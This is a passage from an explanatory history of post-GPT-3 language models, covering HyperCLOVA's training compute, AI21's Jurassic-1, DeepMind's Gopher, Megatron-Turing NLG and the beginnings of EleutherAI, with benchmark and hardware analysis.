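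Naver trained the model on a random sample of its corpus. The paper's abstract describes the model as trained on a "corpus of 560B tokens", which is often misread as meaning all of them. The same check rules this out, because the chips would have had to run at 75% of their peak to process that many tokens in 13.4 days. Naver later trained the 39- and 82-billion-parameter models for longer, on 300 billion tokens, for use in its products. Even then, the 82-billion-parameter model had used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly under half of GPT-3's compute.

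The technology news site VentureBeat made the same mistake when covering the larger model. It wrote that Naver had trained the model on 560 billion tokens, compared with 499 billion for GPT-3, but 499 billion is the size of OpenAI's collection, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Naver's claim that HyperCLOVA had learned 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-3 also seems to compare collections. Dividing the Korean part of Naver's corpus by 6,500 gives about 84 million tokens, or 0.017% of OpenAI's roughly 500 billion.

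Naver did not publish the number of training tokens or the training time for the 204-billion-parameter model, and outside estimates of its compute differ almost tenfold. The lower estimate, 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, comes from the Akronomicon, an online database of large models, which cites no source for it. The higher one, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, assumes that the model was trained on the whole corpus. That would take 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which was rounded down to be cautious. Scaling up the 82-billion-parameter model's training time gives a similar figure, but relies on the same assumption.

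The speed of the 82-billion run gives a rough idea of how long each possibility would have taken on the same 1,024 chips:

| Training tokens (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (the lower estimate) | 5.4 × 10²² | 0.17 | 10 |
| 300 (as for the later 82-billion model) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 | 67 |
| 410 (the higher estimate) | 5 × 10²³ | 1.6 | 91 |
| 560 (the whole corpus) | 6.9 × 10²³ | 2.2 | 124 |

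If the lower estimate is right, the 204-billion-parameter model was, like PanGu-α, huge but barely trained, and probably well short of GPT-3. It would even have used less training compute than the 82-billion-parameter model. If the higher estimate is right, Naver had used more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 within a year of the GPT-3 paper, and its model could plausibly have been as good in Korean as GPT-3 was in English.

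The higher estimate looks closer to the truth. Training took "months", according to VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations*, which draws on an interview with the Naver executive Nako Sung, and ten days would be too short to fit that. Naver's supercomputer had also been running since October 2020, long enough for any of the estimates in the table. But "months" might cover the whole family of models, and 300 billion tokens is as good a guess as 410 billion. When Naver announced the model, Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, wrote that he would wait for technical details to see whether it was comparable to GPT-3. The details Naver published in September were about the smaller model.

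### HyperCLOVA Studio

Naver gave people access to the models through HyperCLOVA Studio, a website where users write and test prompts, with an API much like OpenAI's. Kim and colleagues expected Studio to let designers and planners build prototypes without programmers. They describe three uses inside Naver: chatbots with a set personality, invented customer requests for testing dialogue systems, and titles for shopping promotions.

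Nine experts judged the titles. HyperCLOVA had seen five examples, which took a designer less than ten minutes to prepare. The experts preferred its titles in 46% of comparisons, preferred those of a 580-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 400,000 examples in 35%, and rated the rest as ties. Its titles were about even with those by professional designers, at 33% to 31%.

The generated requests were useful as training data. A classifier sorting requests into 20 categories was right 27% of the time with one real example per category, and 79% of the time once Naver added 25 generated examples per category. With five real examples per category and no generated ones, it was right 83% of the time, so a few more real requests were still better where Naver could get them.

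In September 2021, only Naver's staff could use Studio. A closed beta for outsiders followed in February 2022, and by October 2023 more than a thousand companies and institutions were using it, according to Naver (2023). That month Naver moved the service to a successor model, HyperCLOVA X. In June 2026 Naver released a 4-billion-parameter version for drones and military vehicles, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*. Hyun (2026), in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델*, described a version with about 500 billion parameters as in development.

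## AI21 Labs' white paper on Jurassic-1, a start-up's commercial rival

Huawei, Inspur and Naver trained their models mostly on Chinese or Korean, so their results are hard to compare with GPT-3's. AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv, trained an English model of almost exactly GPT-3's size and ran the same tests on both. It released the model in August 2021, just over fourteen months after the GPT-3 paper, and let any developer sign up to use it, while OpenAI still had a waiting list.

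Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor, founded AI21 in 2017 with Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua, the chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. When Jurassic-1 came out, AI21 had about 40 employees and had raised $34.5 million, VentureBeat reported. Its one earlier product was Wordtune, a writing aid that suggests rephrasings. The Jurassic-1 family consisted of two models, J1-Jumbo with 178 billion parameters and J1-Large with 7.5 billion. Most of the technical detail comes from *Jurassic-1*, a nine-page white paper by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues.

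### What AI21 copied from GPT-3

AI21 took most of its training settings straight from the GPT-3 paper:

| | GPT-3 | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Base learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| Batch size (tokens) | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
| Width | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | about 50,000 | about 256,000 |

AI21 also copied the way OpenAI started its training run, with a learning rate that rose over the first 375 million tokens and a batch size that started at 32,000 tokens and grew. The text came from public sources, and AI21 tried "in part" to reproduce the structure of OpenAI's mix, though the white paper doesn't give each source's share. Copying OpenAI must have saved a good deal of money, because a bad learning rate can ruin a training run and a company with $34.5 million could not afford many failed attempts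 at this size.

Training J1-Jumbo's 178 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This is about 2% more than GPT-3 took.

AI21 rented its computers, which a case study on the PyTorch Foundation's site identifies as Amazon P4d machines containing NVIDIA A100 chips. Lieber and colleagues report using more than 800 GPUs "over many months", but at the speed Naver got from its A100s, about 62 trillion operations a second each, 800 of them would have finished training in 75 days. Perhaps AI21's ran more slowly, or the months include false starts. Lieber and colleagues also mention hardware failures, numbers too large for the chips' number format, and dead attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer). AI21 built its training software on two public packages, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and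 NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

### Fewer, wider layers

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that a network's shape matters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that it hardly does. Levine's group worked at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and two of them, Shashua and Or Sharir, were also at AI21, so the company was relying on a theory its own people had helped develop.

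The theory concerns how well a network can represent dependencies between different parts of its input. If the input tokens are split into two groups and the network's output is a function of the first group multiplied by a function of the second, the network captures hardly any interaction between the groups. More complicated outputs are sums of many such products, and the separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. Levine and colleagues studied a simplified transformer, without its non-linear steps, and proved that its separation rank grows double-exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. Adding layers is therefore very effective at first, but the advantage lasts only up to a depth proportional to the logarithm of the width, after which extra layers help no more than extra width does.

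Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers. They found the predicted transition, and also found that an overly deep network does worse than a shallower, wider one with the same number of parameters. They extended their fitted curve to 175 billion parameters and estimated that the best design would have about 80 layers and a width of 13,500. By this estimate, GPT-3 had too many layers, with 96. This is a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 has twice as many layers as the deepest network they trained.

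AI21 chose 76 layers so that they would divide evenly among the stages of the training pipeline and the width would suit the chips. A chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, but it must process the layers in order. On the same hardware, Lieber and colleagues measured Jurassic-1's shape as faster than GPT-3's by 1.5% in training, 7% when processing many texts at once, and up to 23% when generating text.

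It is unknown whether the new shape made the model better. Lieber and colleagues write that they "put the theory to test", but a test would need a second model with 96 layers and the same training text, which they don't report. They also didn't apply the theory to J1-Large, where it implies a much bigger change. Levine and colleagues' curve gives about 54 layers for a model of that size, but J1-Large has 32, the same as the GPT-3 model of that size. Testing the theory at that size would have cost about a twentieth as much. A deeper J1-Large would have generated text more slowly, which may be why AI21 kept it at 32 layers.

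### Tokens longer than a word

AI21 let tokens span several words, whereas Naver limited each token to at most one word. Jurassic-1's vocabulary of 256,000 items includes "Higgs boson", "marketing campaign" and "ever so slightly" as single tokens. According to VentureBeat, the sentence "Once in a while I like to visit New York City" takes 11 tokens in GPT-3 and 4 in Jurassic-1.

The average saving is smaller than that example suggests. Across five collections of English text, Jurassic-1 uses 0.163 tokens per byte and GPT-3 uses 0.227, a saving of 28%. For computer code and scientific papers with their formatting commands, the saving is 21%. The same number of tokens therefore covers about 39% more English, both in training and in a 2,048-token prompt. If GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were about 210 billion words, J1-Jumbo's were roughly 290 billion words, for nearly the same compute.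 Lieber and colleagues calculated that the shorter encoding and wider layers together make the model nearly 1.8 times as fast as GPT-3's design on the same text.

J1-Jumbo's larger vocabulary requires a bigger table for converting tokens into numbers, with 3.6 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 0.6 billion. This difference accounts for nearly all of J1-Jumbo's lead in size, since the layers of each model hold about 174 billion parameters.

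Some readers doubted that longer tokens were an improvement. In *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum discussion of the release, one commenter pointed out that GPT-3 already did badly at rhymes, acronyms and long additions because its tokens hide letters and digits, and that longer tokens could make this worse. The white paper includes none of the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic tests, which would have been the obvious way to check this.

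### Testing a competitor through its API

Since AI21 didn't have GPT-3's weights, it ran its tests through OpenAI's commercial API. The main comparison covers ten tasks, all zero-shot (without worked examples in the prompt). The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Questions | GPT-3 | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 1,172 | 50.2 | 48.1 |
| School science, easier (ARC-Easy) | 2,376 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
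| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 3,270 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 10,042 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Everyday physical know-how (PIQA) | 1,838 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE-high) | 3,498 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| Middle-school reading exams (RACE-middle) | 1,436 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 277 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Right ending for a story (StoryCloze) | 1,871 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
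| What an ambiguous word refers to (Winogrande) | 1,267 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Average | | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The exact tie is partly luck. J1-Jumbo's biggest lead is 5.4 points on RTE, by far the smallest test, where that amounts to 15 questions. Without RTE, GPT-3 would be ahead by 67.8 to 67.1. Small changes in a question's layout can move a score by more than that. Lieber and colleagues gave J1-Jumbo four of the tests in six formats, which differed only in whether the prompt used "Question:", "question:" or "Q:" and whether one or two line breaks followed. Its score on the harder science questions ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%, a spread about as wide as GPT-3's lead on that test.

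Testing GPT-3 through its API let AI21 give both models identical prompts, which is better than copying the rival's scores from a paper, as Inspur did with PanGu-α. AI21 also published its test code, so anyone with access to both APIs could repeat the comparison. But AI21 couldn't be certain which model it was testing, because OpenAI sold its models under names such as Davinci and Curie without giving their sizes. AI21 inferred that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because its scores were close to those in OpenAI's paper. Lieber and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't match exactly because their prompts differed slightly from OpenAI's, or because the API ran slightly different models. AI21 also chose the tasks, so the table is good evidence of parity on short multiple-choice questions but little evidence about other tasks, such as writing or translation.

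The second comparison looks better for AI21 but is harder to interpret. Lieber and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to text samples from 19 collections. They used the average log-probability per byte because the models had different tokenizers. J1-Jumbo did better on 16 of the 19, with an average of −0.488 against GPT-3's −0.564 (closer to zero is better). Its lead was largest on emails from the energy company Enron, mathematics problems and computer code, and small on general web pages.

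Most of these collections come from the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset for training language models. AI21 also trained on public text, and VentureBeat lists StackExchange and OpenSubtitles, which are both in the Pile, among the sources. Lieber and colleagues don't describe checking whether J1-Jumbo had trained on the test samples themselves. A model trained on a lot of StackExchange text will predict StackExchange well, so I expect much of the lead to reflect the choice of training text. That matters to a customer who works with code, but it doesn't make J1-Jumbo a better model in general.

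AI21 also claimed an advantage in few-shot prompting because its models could fit more examples into the prompt. It tested this on two text classification tasks, and J1-Large improved with more examples than GPT-3's prompt could hold. However, the white paper reports these results only for J1-Large and Curie, the smaller model in each family, and AI21 picked the tasks because they need many examples.

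Outsiders soon ran their own tests. In one, a trivia quiz, J1-Jumbo did clearly worse than GPT-3, though GPT-3 had the benefit of a prompt designed for it.

### AI21 Studio

Unlike the earlier rivals, Jurassic-1 was available to the public. One commenter in the forum discussion wrote that PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA had already matched GPT-3 in size but "came and went" because the public couldn't get at them. AI21 sold access through a website and API called AI21 Studio, and anyone with an email address and a phone number could start at once. Abhishek Iyer, who tried it for VentureBeat in September 2021, found a free allowance of 10,000 tokens a day for J1-Jumbo, which was enough for playing with prompts but too little for running benchmarks. AI21 raised his limit when he asked. It had not yet announced commercial prices.

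Customers could also train their own version of a model on as few as 50 to 100 examples, according to AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. To prevent abuse, AI21 relied on manual review of requests for these custom models and on the daily limit. OpenAI dropped its waiting list three months after Jurassic-1 came out, crediting better safeguards. Competition may also have contributed, but there's no direct evidence that it did.

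The earliest full price comparison, in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is from March 2023. GPT-3 cost $20 per million tokens for both prompts and answers. J1-Jumbo's prompts were free, but its answers cost $250 per million tokens, plus half a cent per request. (The price table is labelled as per 10 million tokens, but a worked example in the same paper implies per million.) Which model was cheaper depended on the lengths of the prompt and answer. Allowing for J1-Jumbo's longer tokens, a prompt of 1,800 GPT-3 tokens with an answer of 80 cost about 3.8 cents on GPT-3 and about 1.9 on J1-Jumbo, while a short question with an answer of 1,000 tokens cost about 2 cents on GPT-3 and about 18 on J1-Jumbo.

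### Questions about bias

AI21 was less open about the model's faults. It declined to comment when VentureBeat asked what it had done to reduce gender, racial and religious bias, and it wouldn't say whether outsiders could audit the model before launch. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher with early access, called AI21's preset examples "about as robust as a chocolate teapot" after using them to get antisemitic statements from the model.

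AI21 reported one measurement of bias, from StereoSet, which tests how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%. J1-Jumbo scored 60.7% and GPT-3 62.0%, which AI21 described as "marginally less biased". On one of the gender tests, J1-Jumbo did worse than GPT-3, scoring 75.4% to GPT-3's 73.3%. Lieber and colleagues warned against making much of a single benchmark. StereoSet also compares ready-made sentences, so it couldn't have caught what Keyes found in text the model wrote itself.

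### AI21 after Jurassic-1

Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told VentureBeat at the launch that he saw nothing fundamentally new in J1-Jumbo but had "little doubt" it would perform as well as GPT-3. He was less sure that anyone could run such a service at a profit against fierce competition.

By the end of its 2023 funding round, AI21 had raised $336 million in total and was valued at $1.4 billion, according to Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round*. It replaced Jurassic-1 with Jurassic-2, and then, in 2024, with a new family of models called Jamba. But its annual revenue stayed below $50 million for several years, according to industry estimates in Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*. In May 2026 AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped selling language models, which it said were "not a sufficient source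 of income on their own", as quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. It kept Maestro, a system for managing AI agents.

Shashua left that July. Reports of his departure disagree about how much AI21 had raised. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* gives $336 million, while Orbach (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, gives $636 million. The lower figure is probably right, because the difference is exactly the $300 million that AI21 reportedly sought from Google and NVIDIA in 2025 and, by Calcalist's account, never received. In November 2026 Shoham and Goshen were still running the company and working on a new product with NVIDIA's support, according to Gilad (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*.

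## Papers from the largest laboratories: Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG

AI21 Labs copied GPT-3's size and most of its settings. DeepMind and the partnership of Microsoft and NVIDIA could afford far more computing power, and each built a dense model that was larger than GPT-3 and trained with more compute. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's Gopher about a year after its training ended. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) described Microsoft and NVIDIA's model.

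| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 280 | 530 |
| Layers | 96 | 80 | 105 |
| Width | 12,288 | 16,384 | 20,480 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Compute by the usual formula (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Gopher took 1.6 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times as much. The increase came entirely from larger model size, since neither model was trained on more tokens than GPT-3.

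### Gopher's design and a flaw in its training

Gopher is a left-to-right transformer like GPT-3, with two changes. One is to normalisation, the step that rescales each token's list of numbers to keep the values in a manageable range. GPT-3 subtracts the list's average and then divides by its spread. Gopher skips the subtraction, which saves a little arithmetic.

The other change concerns word order. GPT-3 learned a separate marker for each of the 2,048 positions in its input, so it has nothing for position 2,049. Gopher uses the distance between two tokens instead. By treating every distance above 2,048 as 2,048, DeepMind could run Gopher on longer texts than those in its training. This improved its predictions of scientific articles and code. Books improved less, which surprised the developers. (The extra matrices for this scheme probably explain why Gopher has 280 billion parameters when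 Kaplan and colleagues' approximation gives 258 billion.)

After training Gopher, DeepMind found a flaw in the process. To save memory, it had stored the model's parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Many adjustments during training were too small to change a number at that precision, so some parameters stayed the same for many steps. DeepMind had tried to prevent this by rounding up or down at random, so that small adjustments would still take effect on average. But when it tested this method on a 417-million-parameter model, the result was still worse than with 32-bit numbers. Keeping a 32-bit copy of each parameter for the adjustments solved the problem. Gopher is therefore probably somewhat worse than a 280-billion-parameter model trained on the same text could have been.

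### Ten terabytes of text

DeepMind had much more text than it used. Its English corpus, MassiveText, holds 2.35 billion documents, or 10.5 terabytes. The 300 billion training tokens come to 12.8% of it, but DeepMind drew on the sources very unevenly:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training mix | Share of the source used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb, DeepMind's own web collection | 506 | 48% | 28% |
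| Books | 560 | 27% | 14% |
| C4, a public set of filtered web pages | 182 | 10% | 16% |
| News | 676 | 10% | 4% |
| Code from GitHub | 422 | 3% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 2% | all, about 1.5 times |

OpenAI, Huawei and Naver had all trained classifiers to pick out pages that resembled good writing. DeepMind used simple rules instead, because a classifier might throw out dialects and styles that were rare in its examples of good writing. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed repetitive pages, and DeepMind also deleted near-duplicates. It checked these steps by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on small samples of the text. The rules greatly improved the models' predictions, and removing duplicates improved them further.

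Microsoft and NVIDIA had a smaller dataset of 339 billion tokens. They took most of their sources from EleutherAI's public dataset, the Pile, and added news, stories and two recent snapshots of Common Crawl, which they filtered with a classifier. Like OpenAI, they repeated their best sources during training, going through Wikipedia 3.2 times and one collection of web pages 3.6 times.

### Why 530 billion parameters need 10 terabytes of memory

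Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes of training memory for each parameter. The parameter itself takes six, two for a rough copy used in most of the arithmetic and four for a precise copy that receives the adjustments (the safeguard that Gopher lacked). The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, takes another six for the same reason. The remaining eight hold two running averages that the training method, Adam, keeps for every parameter. In total:

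530 × 10⁹ × 20 bytes = 10.6 × 10¹² bytes

or 10.6 terabytes. The A100 chips in Selene, the NVIDIA supercomputer used for the project, have 80 gigabytes each, so these numbers alone would fill 133 of them.

Training also needs memory for intermediate results. Each step used a batch of 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Processing the whole batch at once would take another 16.9 terabytes, even if the chips stored only the results at the boundaries between layers and recomputed the rest. Processing one sequence at a time and adding up the gradients reduces this to 8.8 gigabytes.

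### Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism

To train Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and NVIDIA combined three of the techniques that Huawei had used for PanGu-α, because none of them is enough on its own for a model of this size.

Data parallelism, which trains several copies of the model side by side, is simple and fast, but every copy needs the full 10.6 terabytes. The number of copies also can't exceed the number of sequences in a batch, and very large batches make the model worse.

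Tensor parallelism, which Huawei calls op-level model parallelism, splits each layer's multiplications among chips. This divides the memory load among them but, as at Huawei, works well only among the eight chips of a single server.

Pipeline parallelism, with successive groups of layers on different servers, can use slower connections, because only the results at the boundaries between groups have to travel. The cost is idle time while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and empties at the end. With m sequences passing through p groups, the fraction of time in which the chips are busy is

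m / (m + p − 1)

so a long pipeline needs many sequences to keep it full.

Microsoft and NVIDIA divided the 105 layers into 35 groups of three. Each group ran on one server, with its multiplications split among the server's eight chips. One copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs, and each GPU held about 38 gigabytes of the 10.6 terabytes. Data parallelism then multiplied the copies. Smith and colleagues measured the speed with 8, 10 and 12 of them. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that each copy took its sequences one at a time:

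| GPUs | Copies | Sequences per copy | Seconds per step | Speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | Pipeline busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 60.1 | 126 | 88% |
| 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 50.2 | 121 | 85% |
| 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 44.4 | 113 | 82% |

A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second. Adding copies of the model shortened each step but left each copy with fewer sequences to fill its pipeline, which explains more than half of the drop in speed from 126 to 113 teraFLOP/s.

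Those speeds are 36 to 40% of the A100's theoretical peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. They evidently count the recomputed results, as Inspur's figure for Yuan 1.0 did. Applying the usual formula to the step times gives 84 to 93 teraFLOP/s of useful work, or 27 to 30% of the peak. Naver had managed about 62 teraFLOP/s on the same type of chip. At the measured speeds, 270 billion tokens would take between five and seven weeks, not counting interruptions and the slower start with small batches.

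DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or 38 days, on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips. Google links these chips in "pods" of 1,024, with connections fast enough that DeepMind could split layers across a pod without losing much speed and needed a pipeline only between pods. Recomputing results to save memory took 17% of the chips' time, and the pipeline took 9%. Rae and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the run, but this includes the recomputation, so the fair figure to compare with GPT-3's is the 5.0 × 10²³ in the first table.

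Such a large model was also hard to keep stable in training. Microsoft and NVIDIA chose their learning rate by plotting the rates in OpenAI's paper against model size and extending the trend. They also found that training failed if the parameters' random starting values were too spread out.

### Gopher's 152 tests

DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks, including the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level, and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers contributed to. DeepMind found published scores from other language models for 124 of the 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best of these scores on 100 of those 124 tasks, or 81%.

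That percentage makes Gopher's lead look more uniform than it was, because some of the scores it beat were very low. On a BIG-bench task about working out dates, the previous best published score was 17.2%. Gopher scored 44.1%, but DeepMind's smallest model, with 44 million parameters, also beat the previous best with 18.7%.

MMLU is better evidence because GPT-3 had been tested on the same exams, also with five worked examples per subject. Gopher averaged 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Guessing would score 25%, and human experts an estimated 90%. Gopher scored higher than GPT-3 in 55 of the 57 subjects. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes had expected the best model to reach 57% by June 2022.

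Gopher also scored 71.6% on the high-school reading exams (RACE-h), far above GPT-3's 46.8%. But part of this 25-point lead comes from how the two laboratories asked the questions. DeepMind listed the possible answers in the prompt and had the model choose a letter, while OpenAI measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation. When DeepMind tried OpenAI's method, Gopher scored lower and DeepMind's smaller models scored higher. A fine-tuned model with only 223 million parameters had already reached 90.5%, though it may have learned to exploit quirks of the test.

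Gopher did worse than GPT-3 on trivia questions answered from memory. With 64 examples in the prompt, it scored 57.2% on TriviaQA, compared with GPT-3's 71.2%, and 28.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 29.9%. Rae and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause, because Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's mix and 2% of Gopher's. The two models may also have been tested on different selections of TriviaQA questions, which would explain part of the gap on that benchmark.

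### Where a larger model helped

Comparisons with GPT-3 mix the effects of size and training text. DeepMind could separate them because it had trained six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens from the same corpus. The largest, Gopher, scored more than 25% higher than the best smaller model on 79 of the 152 tasks and less than 25% higher on 57. On the other 16 it scored the same or worse.

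| Test (% correct) | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 27.1 | 70.8 |
| Astronomy | 28.9 | 65.8 |
| High-school reading exams | 30.6 | 71.6 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Spotting invalid syllogisms | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning about the order of events | 25.4 | 19.0 |

Increasing model size helped most on tasks that require knowledge, and little or not at all on logic and mathematics. Scores on common-sense tests also improved only modestly, largely because the smaller models already did well. Rae and colleagues concluded that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

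The same division appears within a single fact-checking test, in which models had to judge from memory whether a claim was true, false or impossible to settle from the available evidence. Larger models were steadily better at telling true claims from false ones, and Gopher did so correctly 78% of the time. But models stopped getting better at telling false claims from unsettled ones at about a billion parameters.

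DeepMind's largest model was forty times the size of its second largest, so results from the family don't show how much of the improvement a model of, say, 70 billion parameters would have brought. Gopher's loss was also higher than the trend from the smaller models predicted. Rae and colleagues thought Gopher might be undertrained, or that the trend might bend at this size. The rounding flaw could also have contributed. DeepMind tested the first explanation with its next model, Chinchilla, which was smaller and was trained on far more text.

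### Megatron-Turing NLG against GPT-3

Microsoft and NVIDIA tested their model on far fewer tasks, but stayed closer to OpenAI's methods. They used the same number of examples as OpenAI wherever they could and compared their results with OpenAI's published scores. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with Gopher's zero-shot scores where DeepMind ran the same test:

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | Gopher, zero-shot | Megatron-Turing, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Megatron-Turing, few-shot |
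|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE-h) | 45.5 | – | 47.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 60.5 | – | 78.2 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Ambiguous words (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Physical know-how (PIQA) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
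| Does one sentence follow from another? (ANLI, round 2) | 35.4 | – | 36.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Same sense of a word? (WiC) | 0.0 | – | 48.6 | 55.3 | 58.5 |

Megatron-Turing NLG beat GPT-3 on every test, but its few-shot lead averages only about three points, with three times the parameters. The two big zero-shot leads are weak evidence of greater ability. GPT-3's score of zero on WiC must be a failure of format, since guessing would give 50%. On BoolQ, GPT-3 had scored 75.9% with AI21's prompt, and using that score would shrink the lead from 18 points to about two.

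Gopher and GPT-3 score about the same on the four tests in this table with results for both. DeepMind's evidence that Gopher is clearly better than GPT-3 therefore comes mostly from exams and other tests of knowledge, which Microsoft and NVIDIA did not run.

Smith and colleagues also used a test called HANS to study how the examples in a prompt affect a model's answers. HANS measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when the words they share are misleading. For instance, "The teacher thanked the nurse" does not imply that the nurse thanked the teacher. Without examples, Megatron-Turing NLG was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. With examples it reached 73%, while GPT-2 stayed near 50% regardless of how many examples the prompt included.

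The first two examples mainly taught the format, raising the probability the model gave to the two permitted answers from 70% to 100%. Further examples helped more when they had the same grammatical structure as the question, so the model learned more from them than the format. But the results also depended on the order of the examples and on how many had the answer "true". A few-shot score therefore partly measures how well the developers chose their prompt.

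### What each laboratory wanted

DeepMind intended Gopher as a research tool for its own researchers and ruled out a public release in the model's documentation. Rae and colleagues describe safety as a central motivation. They argue that people will need language to tell advanced AI systems what they want, and that the systems will need it to explain what they are doing. Some proposals for supervising these systems, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, require models that can follow an argument.

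DeepMind also didn't see ever-larger models as its main path. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gopher's developers, told Fortune (2021) that the company did not think "language or scale is the only way to go". *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher together with a study of 21 risks from language models and a new design called RETRO. RETRO looks up relevant passages in a large database while it predicts text, so it needs to store less in its parameters. With 7 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 while using less than a tenth of the training compute.

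Smith and colleagues at Microsoft and NVIDIA begin their paper with the engineering, covering memory and parallelism, and hope that their work will help others build large training systems. Both companies had commercial reasons to care about such systems, because NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out through its cloud service. Microsoft had less need of the model itself, because it had licensed GPT-3 for its own products a year before the announcement.

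Neither group thought its model was ready for general use. When prompted to hold a conversation, Gopher could discuss cell biology quite well, but it generated the false claim that no part of South America speaks French (French Guiana does) and, when asked, replied that it had no doubts about its answers. Larger models in the family responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, though they were better at recognising it. Microsoft and NVIDIA found that their model associated 78% of 323 occupations more with men than with women, and that it described Black people with words such as "lazy" and "animalistic". They had taken no measures against bias in training and advised against deploying the model without them.

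## EleutherAI's released models: GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

The volunteer group EleutherAI wanted to rebuild GPT-3 and release it publicly. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Anyone could download the weights of EleutherAI's models, whereas DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA kept their largest models private.

### A chat server and donated chips

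EleutherAI started in July 2020 on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by several participants, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. There was no formal membership, and anyone could join the server, read the discussions and pick up work. The members wanted outsiders to be able to study a model as capable as GPT-3, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside companies.

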